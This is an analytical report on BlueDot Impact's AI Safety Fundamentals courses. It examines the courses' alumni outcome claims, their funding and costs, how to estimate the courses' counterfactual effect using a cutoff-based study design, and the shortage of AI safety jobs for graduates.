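# AI Safety Fundamentals as an entry route into AI safety work: alumni outcomes, evidence of impact and criticisms

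## The course and what BlueDot has published about its alumni

AI Safety Fundamentals is a free introductory course in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Participants complete assigned readings and then discuss them online in a small group with a facilitator. The course began at the University of Cambridge in 2021 as AGI Safety Fundamentals. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit, took it over in 2022 and now teaches successor courses under other names.

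BlueDot Impact describes its current courses as "the main entry point into the AI safety field" on *Technical AI Safety*, the web page for one of them. That may be right, but the evidence is thin and nearly all of it comes from BlueDot, which uses the same numbers to recruit participants and staff.

### From reading groups to a nonprofit

The reading groups started because a handful of people at Cambridge wanted to work on AI safety but could not find a way into the field. BlueDot Impact, in its profile on the jobs site Impactpool, attributes this to ideas being scattered across the internet and a lack of courses and career paths. Richard Ngo, then a doctoral student at the university, wrote a curriculum that began with arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous, moved on to technical proposals for making it safe, and ended with a week on governance. Dewi Erwan, now BlueDot's chief executive,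 organised the programme. In summer 2021 the organisers opened a round to applicants worldwide, and 168 people took part.

Jamie Bernardi, a machine learning engineer, began running the courses the same year. In *Jamie Bernardi*, an article for a Cambridge college magazine, Bernardi (2023) recalls taking four years to reach the forefront of the field and seeing that others needed a faster route. Demand grew until running the courses replaced Bernardi's own research, and in August 2022 Bernardi, Erwan and Will Saunter founded BlueDot with a seed grant.

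BlueDot Impact's current courses take 25 to 40 hours each, according to its home page. Most people start with AGI Strategy, which surveys where AI development is going and what might steer it. Technical AI Safety is for engineers and researchers, and Frontier AI Governance covers policy. The courses all have nearly the same format. BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* describes three hours of reading and writing followed by a two-hour Zoom call with about eight peers and a facilitator, repeated five times over either five days or five weeks. BlueDot also teaches biosecurity (defence against pandemics and biological weapons) in much the same way, and its totals of people trained include those students.

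The courses have become shorter. In a review of 2023, BlueDot Impact described courses of about five hours a week for two to three months, or roughly 40 to 65 hours in total. BlueDot's most detailed published study of its alumni covers a course that ran before that review, so its results describe a different course from those offered now.

BlueDot Impact's *About us* lists 400 participants in 2022, 900 in 2023, 3,500 in 2024 and a running total above 10,000 in 2026. *(Senior) AI Governance Specialist*, a BlueDot job advert from mid-2025, put the full-time team at five, and BlueDot's *Work with us* later put it at seven. The team reached 20 in 2026, with a plan to grow to 50 within twelve months.

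Most of the money that can be traced to a funder's own pages came through Open Philanthropy, a funder that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The foundation Good Ventures lists an early grant of $2,009,000, made on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, and a July 2023 grant of £1,220,321, which it converts to $1,542,364. Open Philanthropy (2024) announced about $4,977,548 over two years. The largest grant by far came in 2025, and Good Ventures records it as $25,649,888 over three years. The four grants total about $34.2 million, which agrees with BlueDot Impact's statement in a late 2025 post that it had raised $34 million in total since 2022. By 2026, *About us* put the total at $71 million, but it does not name the sources of the other $37 million or so.

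### How BlueDot expects a course to work

In its review of 2023, BlueDot Impact set out a three-step theory of change, which explains how it expects its courses to lead to safer technology. First, it finds people who could have a large effect. The courses were part-time because BlueDot expected the most able people to have demanding jobs already. Second, it tries to motivate and equip them. Participants weigh the arguments for why a problem matters, learn ways to assess risks and remedies, and get an overview of current work. The discussion group gives them a place to debate and a reason to finish the reading. Third, BlueDot connects them to opportunities by asking them at the end of the course what they might do next and by working with recruiters at partner organisations.

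This last step has since become a much bigger part of BlueDot Impact's work. Staff now look for strong participants while a course is still running and introduce them to hiring managers and to the people who run fellowships. These are selective and usually full-time research or policy programmes that many people enter after an introductory course. BlueDot Impact calls this "a talent pipeline, not just a course". It also makes grants to people changing careers.

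Any of the three steps can lead to a good outcome. A count of alumni in safety jobs does not distinguish someone who was already likely to get such a job when BlueDot found them from someone who first considered the field during the course.

### The 2022 cohort study

In 2024 BlueDot Impact published a study of the people who had received offers for the alignment course in early 2022. (Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend.) Erwan and Bernardi ran the course, using Ngo's curriculum, some months before BlueDot existed. They offered places to 342 of the 450 applicants, about three in four.

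Applicants had supplied a CV or LinkedIn profile and described their experience in AI safety and their career plans. BlueDot judged from these applications that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety when they got their offers. Two years later it looked each person up online, checking LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blog posts for signs of work motivated by AI safety. It also surveyed alumni in January 2024. It concluded that 123 of the 342 now worked on AI safety roughly full time.

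BlueDot reports this as 37% of the 342, though the division gives 36%. A denominator of about 332 would give 37%, so a few people may have been excluded from the count. BlueDot doesn't mention this, and the difference is too small to matter.

The 342 were people who had been offered a place, and some may never have come. BlueDot did not track attendance in 2022. Some facilitators sent in a form after each session, but it was mostly ignored, so nobody knows how many of the 342 came every week. The study therefore cannot give a rate for people who finished the course, or make the obvious comparison between regular attenders and people who dropped out early.

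BlueDot subtracts the 18 from the 123 and treats the remaining 105 as people who had entered the field since applying. But 105 is a net change, so it undercounts entrants by however many of the original 18 had stopped working on AI safety by 2024. If 105 is correct, 32% of the 324 people who were not yet in the field when they applied had entered it within about two years.

BlueDot then sorted the 105 by what they had written in their applications. Twenty had expressed no interest in a career in AI safety, either because they planned to do something else or because they had no career plans. The other 85 had said they wanted to work in the field and had tentative plans for getting there. Based on survey answers from these 85, BlueDot claims that the course helped them find good roles sooner and do more in them.

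BlueDot makes a stronger claim about the 20, that most of them would not be working on AI safety had they not taken the course. It based this on their survey responses and on a comparison of their plans from January 2022 with what they went on to do. In the study's conclusion, however, BlueDot credits the course with all 20. The earlier claim is more careful and is the better one to quote.

BlueDot does not give the survey's response rate or say how it decided that someone's work was motivated by AI safety. It also does not report how many of the full 342 had expressed no interest in a safety career. The 20 of them who entered the field would be 67% of that group if it numbered 30, but only 13% if it numbered 150. The study also had no comparison group. The count of 123 could be too low, because a search of public profiles will miss people who keep their work off the internet, such as some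 in government posts.

Despite these limitations, this is the best evidence BlueDot has published on alumni outcomes, because it covers a named cohort, gives a denominator, and counts people before and after the course.

### What a place cost

BlueDot Impact says the 2022 course cost roughly £440 a student, but does not itemise the figure. If everyone offered one of the 342 places counts as a student, the total was about £150,000. That is about £1,430 for each of the 105 additional people in the field, or about £7,500 for each of the 20 who had stated no interest. If "most of the 20" means 12 people, the last figure rises to about £12,500.

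The lowest of these figures is based on crediting the course with all 105 careers, which BlueDot itself does not do. The two higher ones leave out any effect the course had on the other 85. All three are small compared with a year's pay for one professional; BlueDot's 2025 advert for a governance specialist offered £70,000 to £100,000. The course was cheap if even a handful of the 20 owed their careers to it.

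The same calculation would be misleading for BlueDot's 2026 budget, because in 2022 the money paid for little more than an online discussion course. BlueDot has now awarded $12.6 million in grants, and its career transition grants run from $20,000 to $200,000 each. BlueDot Impact's *Programs* advertises an eight-week fellowship in San Francisco with flights, housing and food paid for, and a week for would-be founders with up to $200,000 in funding. BlueDot also pays 20 staff, most of them in San Francisco and London.

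Spending per place on the online courses may have fallen even as BlueDot's total spending rose steeply. In 2022 the logistics took one person three months of full-time work, and two people also spent two weeks reading applications. By 2024 software handled most of this, and the logistics of a course took about a fifth of one person's time. Dividing the $71 million by 10,000 people gives $7,100 a head, but this is not the cost per student, because it counts money raised rather than spent, and a good part of that money pays for grants and residential programmes.

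### Claims since 2024

BlueDot appears not to have repeated the study for a later cohort. Since that study, it has published only isolated figures, mostly on web pages and in job adverts, without explaining how it reached them.

In a 2025 post about its plans for new courses, BlueDot Impact reported that around 1,000 graduates worked in "high-impact jobs", and it repeated the number in a mid-2025 advert for a governance specialist. In another advert from that year, it said it planned to place 1,000 people in high-impact roles during 2025 alone; neither the home page nor *About us* gives the result. In its undated Impactpool profile, it claims that "hundreds" of graduates work at three employers: the AI companies Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI). Its boldest claim, on the home page in November 2026, was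 that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles within six months of completing a course". On the page for the technical course, also from 2026, it claimed much more vaguely that "100s" of the people trained now work on making AI go well.

| Date | Claim about alumni | Total behind it | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 123 work about full time on AI safety | 342 offers in 2022 | 36% |
| 2025 | Around 1,000 in "high-impact jobs" | About 5,000 trained | 20% |
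| Undated | "Hundreds" at three named employers | Over 7,000 trained | Under 15% at those three |
| 2026 | 25% in "impactful roles" within six months | Over 10,000 trained | 2,500 people, if it holds for all |
| 2026 | "100s" working on making AI go well | Over 10,000 trained | Under 10% |

These figures do not form a series. BlueDot does not define "high-impact job" or "impactful role", and both could include work in biosecurity. Read literally, the last two rows contradict each other, since 2,500 people are not "100s", and the last row is also lower than the count from a year earlier. Loose wording on a course page probably explains this, but the inconsistency suggests that nobody keeps the pages consistent with a single record of where alumni work.

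BlueDot Impact's totals for people trained are also inconsistent. The history in *About us* gives 400 for 2022 and 900 for 2023, or 1,300 in two years. BlueDot's review of 2023 gives over 2,000 graduates of its AI safety courses since 2022, and counts the 100 people on its biosecurity pilot separately. A few months later, a job advert titled *Product Manager* gave 2,500 over two years for both subjects. The *AGI Strategy* page gives 10,000+ alumni in one paragraph and 12,000 people trained in another, while a page describing the organisation still gives 5,000 people and $35 million. BlueDot does not explain these differences. Some will come from pages it has not updated, and others perhaps from sometimes counting people who started a course and sometimes those who finished it.

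There seems to be no public count of alumni by employer. *AGI Strategy* and *Technical AI Safety* both list 25 organisations where alumni work, including Anthropic, OpenAI, the think tank RAND, NATO, *Time* magazine and BlueDot's own funder, Coefficient Giving. They don't give the number of alumni at each organisation, and one is enough for it to be listed. They also don't show whether alumni joined these organisations before or after taking the course. Some may already have worked there, since BlueDot recruits people who hold good jobs and its review of 2023 counted staff at major AI companies among its graduates.

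Evidence from employers would be more convincing. A survey could ask the current fellows of a research programme, or the members of a safety team, whether they had ever taken the course, but no such survey appears to be public. The closest is *Survey results* by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that asked 38 people running AI safety organisations about their hiring. When these leaders recommended ways to gain the right skills, they named BlueDot's courses more often than any other programme. Several thought that a BlueDot course or a fellowship could teach someone with talent or one to three years of relevant experience enough about AI to get hired, except in technical research. This is good evidence that the course has a reputation among employers, but it doesn't show how many alumni they have hired.

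### Testing the 25% claim

The size of the field offers a rough check on the 25% figure. BlueDot Impact estimated in the description of an October 2026 podcast episode that "something like two to three thousand people" work full time on making AI go well. About a year earlier it had put the number working full time on AI safety at roughly 2,000. If the 25% held for everyone BlueDot has trained, and if an impactful role meant a full-time job in AI safety, 2,500 of its 10,000 alumni would have found such jobs within six months, which is about the size of the entire field. That cannot be right, because the field also includes people who were in it before 2021 and people who came in by other routes.

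Part of the excess is easy to explain. The claim covers graduates, and not everyone who starts a course completes it. If three-quarters did, a quarter of graduates would be about 1,900 people. Some alumni finished less than six months ago. Others studied biosecurity and went to work on that. People also leave jobs, so more alumni will have landed a role at some point than hold one today. The estimate of the field's size is also only a guess, made by people with an interest in describing the field as too small.

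The 2022 result also cannot hold for all 10,000. If 36% of them had gone into full-time AI safety work, that would be 3,600 people, more than BlueDot's highest estimate of the whole field. Later and larger cohorts must have entered the field at a lower rate than the first few hundred people, at least by the definition BlueDot used in 2024.

So the 25% figure must be based on a narrower group of graduates, or a looser definition of AI safety work, than it appears to be. BlueDot may have measured only one recent group of graduates, or only those who answered a survey. It may also have counted fellowships, internships, part-time work or policy jobs in which AI is one subject among several. Any of these would be reasonable to report if clearly labelled, but without a label, prospective participants can't use the figure to estimate their chance of getting a full-time job in AI safety.

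## How much of the change the course caused

In the two years after the 2022 alignment course, the number of people from that cohort working on AI safety rose by 105. BlueDot can take credit only for the part of the rise that would not have happened without the course. Measuring that part requires an estimate of what the same people would have done had they not taken the course, which a before-and-after count does not provide.

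People apply because they already care about the subject. Most early participants had read a book or a few blog posts about AI safety before applying, and 85 of the 105 said in their applications that they wanted to work in the field. Some of the rise is therefore probably a selection effect, meaning that it reflects who got in rather than what the course did for them.

The job market also changed. Applicants described their plans in January 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. By early 2024, when BlueDot looked everyone up, AI was constantly in the news and the field was hiring. According to BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact*, graduates by then had far more opportunities than in 2022, and so did the applicants BlueDot had rejected.

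One of BlueDot's founders, who ran the course in its early years, conceded in 2024 that participants' later steps can never show what they would have done without the course, because people take courses on subjects that already interest them. The founder still thought courses were essential to a young field. Before this one existed, people usually advised newcomers to read through an online forum of research posts or ask a researcher for a call. The forum mixed important papers with half-formed ideas, and the calls took up researchers' time and put off anyone afraid of looking foolish. A curriculum put the best material in order and gave people a common vocabulary for criticising it.

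Much of that benefit would not show up in a count of careers. A researcher who no longer has to explain the basics to every newcomer benefits without taking the course. But the founder also granted that people willing to work through the unsorted material on their own were likely to become successful researchers anyway, so the course mainly saved them time.

### Never, later or less well

A placement rate combines people who, without the course, would never have entered the field, would have entered later, or would have entered at the same time but done worse work. Measuring the course's effect on each group requires different evidence.

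BlueDot's candidates for the "never" group are the 20 alumni of the 2022 course who had expressed no interest in a safety career. Career plans are a poor predictor of what people later do, and these people made theirs before ChatGPT was released. People who sign up for a two-month course on alignment are also more interested in the field than "no career plans" suggests. A convincing test would follow similar people who did not take the course, and would run long enough to count those who enter the field slowly.

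BlueDot claims that the course improved speed and quality for the other 85. Speed is fairly easy to check by comparing when alumni and similar non-participants got their first jobs in the field. A count at a single date is not enough, because if the course brings people in six months early, more alumni than non-participants will have jobs after a year, but the numbers will be level after five.

The course's effect on the quality of people's work is much harder to measure. Employers or expert reviewers would have to rate the work without knowing who had taken the course. Even then, comparing only people who had found jobs could mislead. If the course helps weaker candidates get hired, employed alumni might look worse on average than their colleagues, even if the course had improved every one of them.

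The distinction greatly affects how much the course is worth. Suppose 12 of the 20 each have a five-year career because of the course, for a total of 60 years of work. If the other 85 all started six months sooner, that adds about 42 years, but if they started one month sooner, it adds only about seven. BlueDot has published nothing that would help decide which of these estimates is closer.

### Asking the alumni

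Most programmes deal with the problem by asking participants what difference the programme made. MATS, a selective research fellowship in AI safety, has published more of this kind of evidence than most. *MATS alumni impact analysis* reports a survey that 46% of alumni answered. Of the respondents, 78% said a publication of theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, but this figure doesn't separate those who thought it possible from those who thought it probable. About 10% thought MATS had brought publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% by one to six months.

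In the same survey, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that keen would probably have looked for another route into AI safety work.

Alumni who answer a survey may also differ from those who don't. In an unsigned analysis of a later survey with 123 respondents, MATS (2026) warns that engaged and successful alumni were the most likely to answer, and treats the results as an upper bound on the programme's impact. The same caution applies to BlueDot's 2024 survey.

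Arb Research, a consultancy, went further in *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, its study of a programme in which volunteers work on research projects in teams. It traced the careers of 101 participants itself instead of relying on their replies. It picked out those who did more safety research after the camp than before, and judged whether each would have succeeded without it. An outsider's judgement is better evidence than a grateful participant's, but it is still a guess about each person, and Arb Research had no group of similar non-participants to check it against.

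### An audit of 17 programmes

In 2026 an evaluation specialist audited what 17 AI safety programmes, including BlueDot, MATS and AI Safety Camp, publish about their results. The specialist was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programmes. They used AI to find the figures, then checked each one against the live page.

| What the programme publishes | Programmes, out of 17 |
|---|---|
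| A comparison group, control group or follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort ran | 0 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| A full cost per outcome | 1 |
| Caveats next to its headline figure | 2 |

The zero in the first row is the most important figure. Programmes that discuss the counterfactual rely on participants' own reports. But programmes also have scores and contact details for the many applicants they reject, so they already have most of what they need to compare participants with rejected applicants.

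The auditor singled out BlueDot's 25% claim for lacking a definition, denominator or method. That criticism of the claim is fair, but it is incomplete as a judgment of BlueDot because it leaves out the more careful 2022 study.

The auditor also found that the programmes with the most money tended to share the fewest details, although MATS is among the best funded and publishes a good deal. AI Safety Camp may have commissioned its outside assessment because it was struggling to raise money. A programme whose funders are satisfied has less reason to pay for one.

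### Comparing people on either side of the cutoff

The audit came with a proposal for a better study, a regression discontinuity. This design estimates a programme's effect by comparing people who scored just above an admission cutoff with people who scored just below it. Researchers have used it to study early-career research grants and a start-up accelerator. It needs no new cohort and no survey:

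1. Choose the outcome before looking at any data. The proposal uses full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, with publications as a second measure.
2. Retrieve the scores from past application rounds and find the cutoff in each.
3. Look up applicants from both sides on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings. Ideally, the person doing this does not know who got in.
4. Compare the two sides, concentrating on the people nearest the cutoff.

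Stronger applicants should do better with or without the course, so the analysis has to separate that slope from any jump at the cutoff. A simple version fits

Y = a + b(s − c) + τD + d·D(s − c).

Y is 1 for someone who works full time on AI safety after 18 months and 0 for anyone else, s is the applicant's score, and c is the cutoff. D is 1 for applicants at or above the cutoff and 0 for those below. The terms b and d let the slope differ on the two sides, and τ is the jump in Y at the cutoff. If applicants who score a point apart on either side of the cutoff are otherwise alike, only the admission decision could have caused the jump.

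That assumption is reasonable when scores are noisy, as they seem to be in this field. In another unsigned analysis, MATS (2026) found that applications explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. A coding test that helped people get in had almost no relation to those ratings. These figures cover only admitted applicants, which makes applications look less informative than they are across the whole pool. They still suggest that the order of two applicants with nearly equal scores is close to chance.

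Scores are informative across the whole pool. BlueDot Impact's *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* compared admission decisions with facilitators' later picks of strong participants and found the two consistent. This reflects well on BlueDot's admissions process, but it also means that comparing everyone admitted with everyone rejected would overstate the course's effect.

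### How well the design fits BlueDot

In 2022 BlueDot's founders rejected only 108 of 450 applicants, too few to include many who narrowly missed a place. There are far more such applicants now. In April 2026, BlueDot Impact (2026) wrote that it rejects more than half of applications to AGI Strategy and about 75% of applicants to Frontier AI Governance. It assesses applicants against set criteria and now records attendance, so it probably has the data needed to compare those who narrowly missed a place with those who took the course.

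AGI Strategy is a better course to study than the governance course. BlueDot Impact says most people it rejects from the latter applied to the wrong course. Many want help with corporate compliance, for example, so they can't usefully be treated as near-misses. The governance course also requires AGI Strategy or equivalent knowledge, so for most participants a study would measure the effect of a second course.

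Measuring the course's effect requires a comparison, because BlueDot Impact selects for people who are already looking for jobs, and a good number of them would probably find jobs even if the course did nothing. It looks for people "already taking action", such as applying for roles, going to events and talking to people in the field. It also tells prospective applicants to ask themselves whether they will act fully on the course within six months. On its home page, BlueDot Impact reports the share of graduates who land a role within six months.

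The readings are free online and a new round of AGI Strategy starts every month, so some applicants rejected just below the cutoff will study alone or get in on a second attempt. This shrinks the measured gap between them and people just above the cutoff. The standard correction for people who get in later is to divide the difference in outcomes at the cutoff by the difference in attendance. If people just above the cutoff were 4 percentage points more likely to enter the field and 50 percentage points more likely to have taken the course, the estimated effect of taking it would be 8 percentage points for those whose attendance depended on the decision. This doesn't correct for people who read the curriculum alone. For them, the study would measure what the discussion group, contacts and introductions add to the readings, which is arguably what a funder should want to know, since the readings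 are free anyway.

### How many people it would take

The 2022 figures show why small studies would be of limited use. About 36% of the 342 people offered places were working on AI safety two years later. Nobody has looked up the 108 who were turned down. If someone did and found that 26% of them had also entered the field, the gap between the groups would be 10 percentage points.

The gap would be 10 percentage points. Its 95% margin of error would be

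1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64 / 342 + 0.26 × 0.74 / 108) ≈ 0.097,

or about 9.7 points either way. The true gap could then plausibly lie anywhere from 0.3 to 19.7 points. In a cohort of 342, that is the difference between one extra career and 67.

Even this comparison would be biased in the course's favour, because it includes all the rejected applicants, even weak ones. If the admitted group would have been 5 points ahead without the course, selection would account for half of the 10-point gap. Comparing only applicants near the cutoff reduces this bias but also shrinks the sample. With 50 people on each side and the same rates, the margin of error grows to 18 points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 650 people on each side, and more for a regression that also estimates slopes.

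Most fellowships could not do this alone. MATS reports making about 120 offers for its summer 2026 cohort and putting 63 people on a waiting list. At the rates used above, comparing those two groups would give a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. MATS also has an earlier cutoff, where roughly the top 600 applicants advance to its final stage, but people who barely pass it almost never get a place. A study there would compare two groups who mostly did not attend. The auditor therefore suggested pooling several programmes, which would give their average effect but little information about any one programme.

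BlueDot is large enough to do the study by itself. Jack & Jill's recruitment advert *Course Operations Lead at BlueDot Impact* describes more than 100 applications a day and growth from 3,000 to over 10,000 participants a year. The advert is a weak source, but if it is roughly right and BlueDot rejects half of its applicants, BlueDot will receive 20,000 or more applications a year. If one in twenty applicants scored just above the cutoff and as many just below, each group would have 1,000 people, and the margin of error on the difference between their entry rates would be about 4 percentage points. Entry rates must be lower now than in 2022, so the effect is probably smaller too. Rates of 10% and 7%, for instance, would give a difference of 3 points with a margin of error of about 2.4.

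The course could have an effect even if a study found no clear difference. A study with a margin of error of 4 points could easily miss a true effect of 2 points, which could be worth paying for when a place costs a few hundred pounds.

### Objections to the study

Someone who works on ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, pointed out that a cutoff study would miss the participants who matter most. In a group of 15, the top three may achieve more than the other 12 combined, and none of those three scores near the cutoff. The auditor replied that people that good are also the most likely to succeed without help. That is plausible, but the study is meant to replace guesses like this. Bringing one exceptional career forward by a few months could also be worth more than several ordinary ones.

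The study can show whether admitting the next few hundred people does any good, but not whether a small fellowship should exist. BlueDot's funders are paying for expansion, so the first question is close to the one they face.

A member of MATS's staff objected that speed matters more than proof, because AGI may be only a few years away, each cohort is valuable, and the results that count take another 6 to 18 months to appear. Mentors also volunteer their time and would not accept fellows chosen by lottery. These are good reasons for MATS not to randomise admissions. They are weak objections to following up people it accepted or rejected two years ago, because that would not change any cohort. The follow-up would also show how long each group took to find a first job, which is relevant if the aim is to speed people up.

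A lottery would also be easier for BlueDot than for MATS, because BlueDot has no mentors to satisfy. It could draw lots among borderline applicants only, after warning everyone in advance. Random selection would remove most doubts about whether the two groups were alike.

The same staff member said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail several times without publishing the results, and probably did the same for its other large grantees. If so, BlueDot's main known funder may have better evidence than the public does, but nobody appears to have confirmed that an evaluation of BlueDot exists. Choosing among grants is also a different task from estimating a course's effect, and applicants deciding whether to spend 25 hours on a course cannot use an unpublished evaluation.

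Another objection is that selection is useful in itself. If BlueDot finds capable people among thousands of applicants and introduces them to employers, it saves those employers work even if nobody learns anything from the course. The auditor accepted this and suggested asking hiring managers what it would have cost them to find the same person. This benefit is an argument for screening people, but not necessarily for teaching them.

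Privacy is a practical obstacle because applicants supplied their details to get onto a course, not to have their careers studied. A programme would need fresh consent or a documented legal assessment of its grounds for using the data, and it should remove names before analysis. A consent box on the application form would solve the problem for future rounds.

An organisation could also run the study privately and publish the result only if it is flattering. To prevent this, it could publish its outcome definitions and analysis plan before anyone opens the data, or let an outsider run the study.

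### Responses to the audit

Soon after the audit appeared, ML4Good, which was not among the 17 programmes, published an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment gives a survey response rate, an estimate for people who did not reply, a full cost per outcome and some caveats. ML4Good chose its outcome measures before it surveyed alumni, though not before the cohorts ran. ML4Good has no comparison group yet but says it will aim for one with its next cohort.

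BlueDot does not seem to have replied to the audit or published a follow-up of rejected applicants.

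## Whether there are jobs for the graduates

A course adds people to a field only if someone pays them to work in it. AI safety organisations complain that they can't find the staff they need, yet one vacancy can attract hundreds of applications. The evidence suggests the shortage is mainly of experienced people who already know the field, and an introductory course produces few such people.

### From the course to a job

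In April 2026 Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that train people to work in AI safety, described the usual route for researchers. It starts with a BlueDot course, followed by ARENA, a machine-learning bootcamp, and then SPAR, where participants work part-time on a research project with a mentor. A fellowship such as MATS comes next, then a junior research job.

Competition gets much stiffer after the first step. SPAR received 6,000 applications for a 2026 round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Kairos (2026), which runs SPAR, expected to accept well over 500 people. A newcomer to the field who reviewed about three years of published material on hiring found that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

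| Stage | Places | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| AGI Strategy | A new round every month | Under 50% |
| SPAR | Over 500 in one 2026 round | At least 8% |
| MATS, summer 2026 | About 120 offers | About 20% of those in the final stage |
| All research fellowships | 2,000 to 2,500 in 2026 | Under 3% at many |
| Fellowships for other roles | About 300 in 2026 | 2% or less at three programmes in 2025 |
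| One special-projects job | 1 | 0.15% (670 applicants) |

Multiplying these rates would not give a BlueDot graduate's chance of a job, because people skip stages, apply to several programmes at once and try again after a rejection. Someone who applies to ten fellowships may have a fair chance of getting into one.

Even so, most BlueDot graduates can't go on to a fellowship. If BlueDot now trains 10,000 people a year, as a recruitment advert suggests, and all 2,500 fellowship places went to its graduates, three-quarters of the graduates would not get one. The real share must be higher, because fellowships also take people who never took the course. The 2,500 places may include SPAR, which is only part-time and, at two rounds a year, could account for nearly half of them.

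Many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, so places are not the only limit. Some people who are accepted finish one fellowship and start another because they can't get a job. People in the field call this "fellowship hopping".

MATS reports that 80% of its participants before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. Someone who combined figures from several programmes also got about 80%, but warned that the figure might be unreliable. Short or remote programmes may well have lower rates. Nobody appears to have followed one intake of BlueDot students through all these stages, so there is no figure for how many drop out at each.

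### Too few supervisors

In late 2025 MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who said the field has many talented junior researchers but too few senior people to supervise them. A senior researcher can mentor only a few people well, so an organisation with money to spare may still be unable to take on juniors. It hires people who need little supervision, and it relies heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues because a bad hire would do too much damage.

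This shortage tends to perpetuate itself. Junior researchers learn to work independently by working under a supervisor, so organisations that hire only independent researchers train few of the supervisors they will need later.

The interviewees thought AI was raising hiring standards further. Senior engineers notice badly designed AI-written code and can correct it, while juniors often accept it and someone has to rewrite it later. Organisations expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. They expected more demand for people who can choose good research questions, exercise judgement and direct AI systems.

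MATS describes its report as a synthesis of impressions. It picked the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, interviewed few people in governance and did not count vacancies. It also runs a fellowship, so it has an interest in the report's conclusion that fellowships are crucial to hiring. Not every interviewee blamed a lack of supervisors, as some large organisations had room for more staff but couldn't get approval for the posts.

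BlueDot heard much the same from employers. In *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, hiring managers most wanted people who could lead work independently and who cared about the risks of AI. Most of these organisations were small and couldn't match the pay at big technology companies. BlueDot argues that capable outsiders mainly lack an understanding of the risks and of how they might contribute, and that its 30-hour course provides this. If so, the course should help an engineer with ten years' experience more than a recent graduate, who also lacks experience.

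Kairos is more optimistic about young people. It now expects its best participants to need five to nine months before they do useful work, down from one to three years, but this estimate covers only roughly the top tenth of people in SPAR. Kairos also identified about 80 people who had taken full-time safety jobs after its programmes. It found them with an AI agent and checked each by hand, which makes the count credible, but it doesn't say how many participants it searched for.

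### Research posts and other posts

The supply of candidates differs greatly by role. Kairos and Constellation report that an advert for a research job often attracts dozens of qualified applicants. An advert for a non-research job may attract hundreds, but only zero to five of them meet the core requirements of commitment to the mission, knowledge of AI safety and general competence. The hardest people to find include programme managers, chiefs of staff, founders and communications staff.

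Kairos and Constellation blame the training available for the shortage of generalists, the field's term for people who run projects and organisations. There are about 20 fellowships for researchers and roughly seven for everyone else. A young person who would make a good manager therefore has a reason to train as a researcher, and may never switch. Kairos and Constellation base this on two years of running programmes and conversations with about 30 senior people. They published it to announce a residency for generalists, so they had something to promote. Still, the 80,000 Hours survey of 38 leaders also suggests a shortage. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) lists chiefs of staff and people with policy experience among the hardest to hire, along with Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know the field.

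Policy jobs often have requirements that an online course can't meet. Many require the applicant to live in Washington or Brussels, and some require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree. Employers also want people with first-hand experience of how government works. But the reviewer found almost no recent public information on what governance organisations need, so the shortage there is hard to estimate.

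An experienced recruiter disagreed that the field should hire more professional managers, arguing that a researcher can learn to manage people adequately, but a manager with a business degree can't easily acquire the technical understanding needed to set priorities. This is a good argument for promoting researchers to lead research teams. It applies less to jobs such as organising conferences or running a recruitment round.

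BlueDot's AGI Strategy course takes people from any profession, so it could supply candidates for these posts as well as for research. BlueDot hasn't published how many of its alumni went into each.

### Experienced people who can't get in

Interviews in 2026 with 18 professionals moving into AI safety from other fields suggest that such people are not in demand, although they ought to be if employers are short of experience. The 18 had 15 years' experience on average, and most had spent hundreds of hours on courses, applications and conferences. Seven could no longer justify continuing. One went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team.

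The interviewers also spoke to seven people who run organisations or recruit for them. One hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 candidates a round who looked ready to advance immediately. Others had trouble with CVs written by AI to match the advert, or found that people with impressive careers did poorly in work trials. The interviewees described preferring to leave a post empty rather than risk the wrong hire.

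The sample was small, and most of the professionals had responded to the interviewers' earlier article about hiring problems, so people with bad experiences were probably more likely to take part. The interviewers did not separate those who had found jobs from those still looking. The interviews can't show how often experienced applicants fail, but they show that an unfilled vacancy doesn't prove that nobody suitable applied.

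They also seem to conflict with the 80,000 Hours survey, in which several leaders asked for far less experience outside technical research. Those leaders may have been describing the minimum they would consider, and when hundreds apply, the person hired will usually have much more.

### When an alumnus takes a job someone else could have done

Suppose an alumnus gets a job for which the runner-up was equally good. The alumnus has a new career, but the field has no more capacity than it would have had anyway. Because of this displacement, even a perfect study of how the course changed alumni's careers would overstate what it added to the field. A simple formula allows for both problems:

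net additions = placements × share who would not otherwise have entered × share of jobs that would not otherwise have been filled as well

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 alumni get jobs, 40% of them would not have entered the field without the course, and 50% of the jobs would otherwise have stayed empty or gone to a weaker candidate. The course has then added 100 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 people.

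The formula treats the two shares as independent, but they may not be. The course added 40 people if all 40 who owe their careers to it took jobs that were hard to fill, and none if they all took jobs with an equally good runner-up. Either pattern is plausible. A civil servant who had never considered AI safety might fill a policy post that had been open for months, while a computer science student who discovered the field through the course would compete with dozens of others for junior research jobs.

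The field still gains a person if the runner-up takes another safety job that would have stayed empty, but not if they go back to their old profession.

Displacement is probably high in junior research posts and lower in senior and non-research posts, judging by the evidence from employers. BlueDot could therefore add more people to the field by placing 50 alumni in posts that employers struggle to fill than by placing 100 in popular ones.

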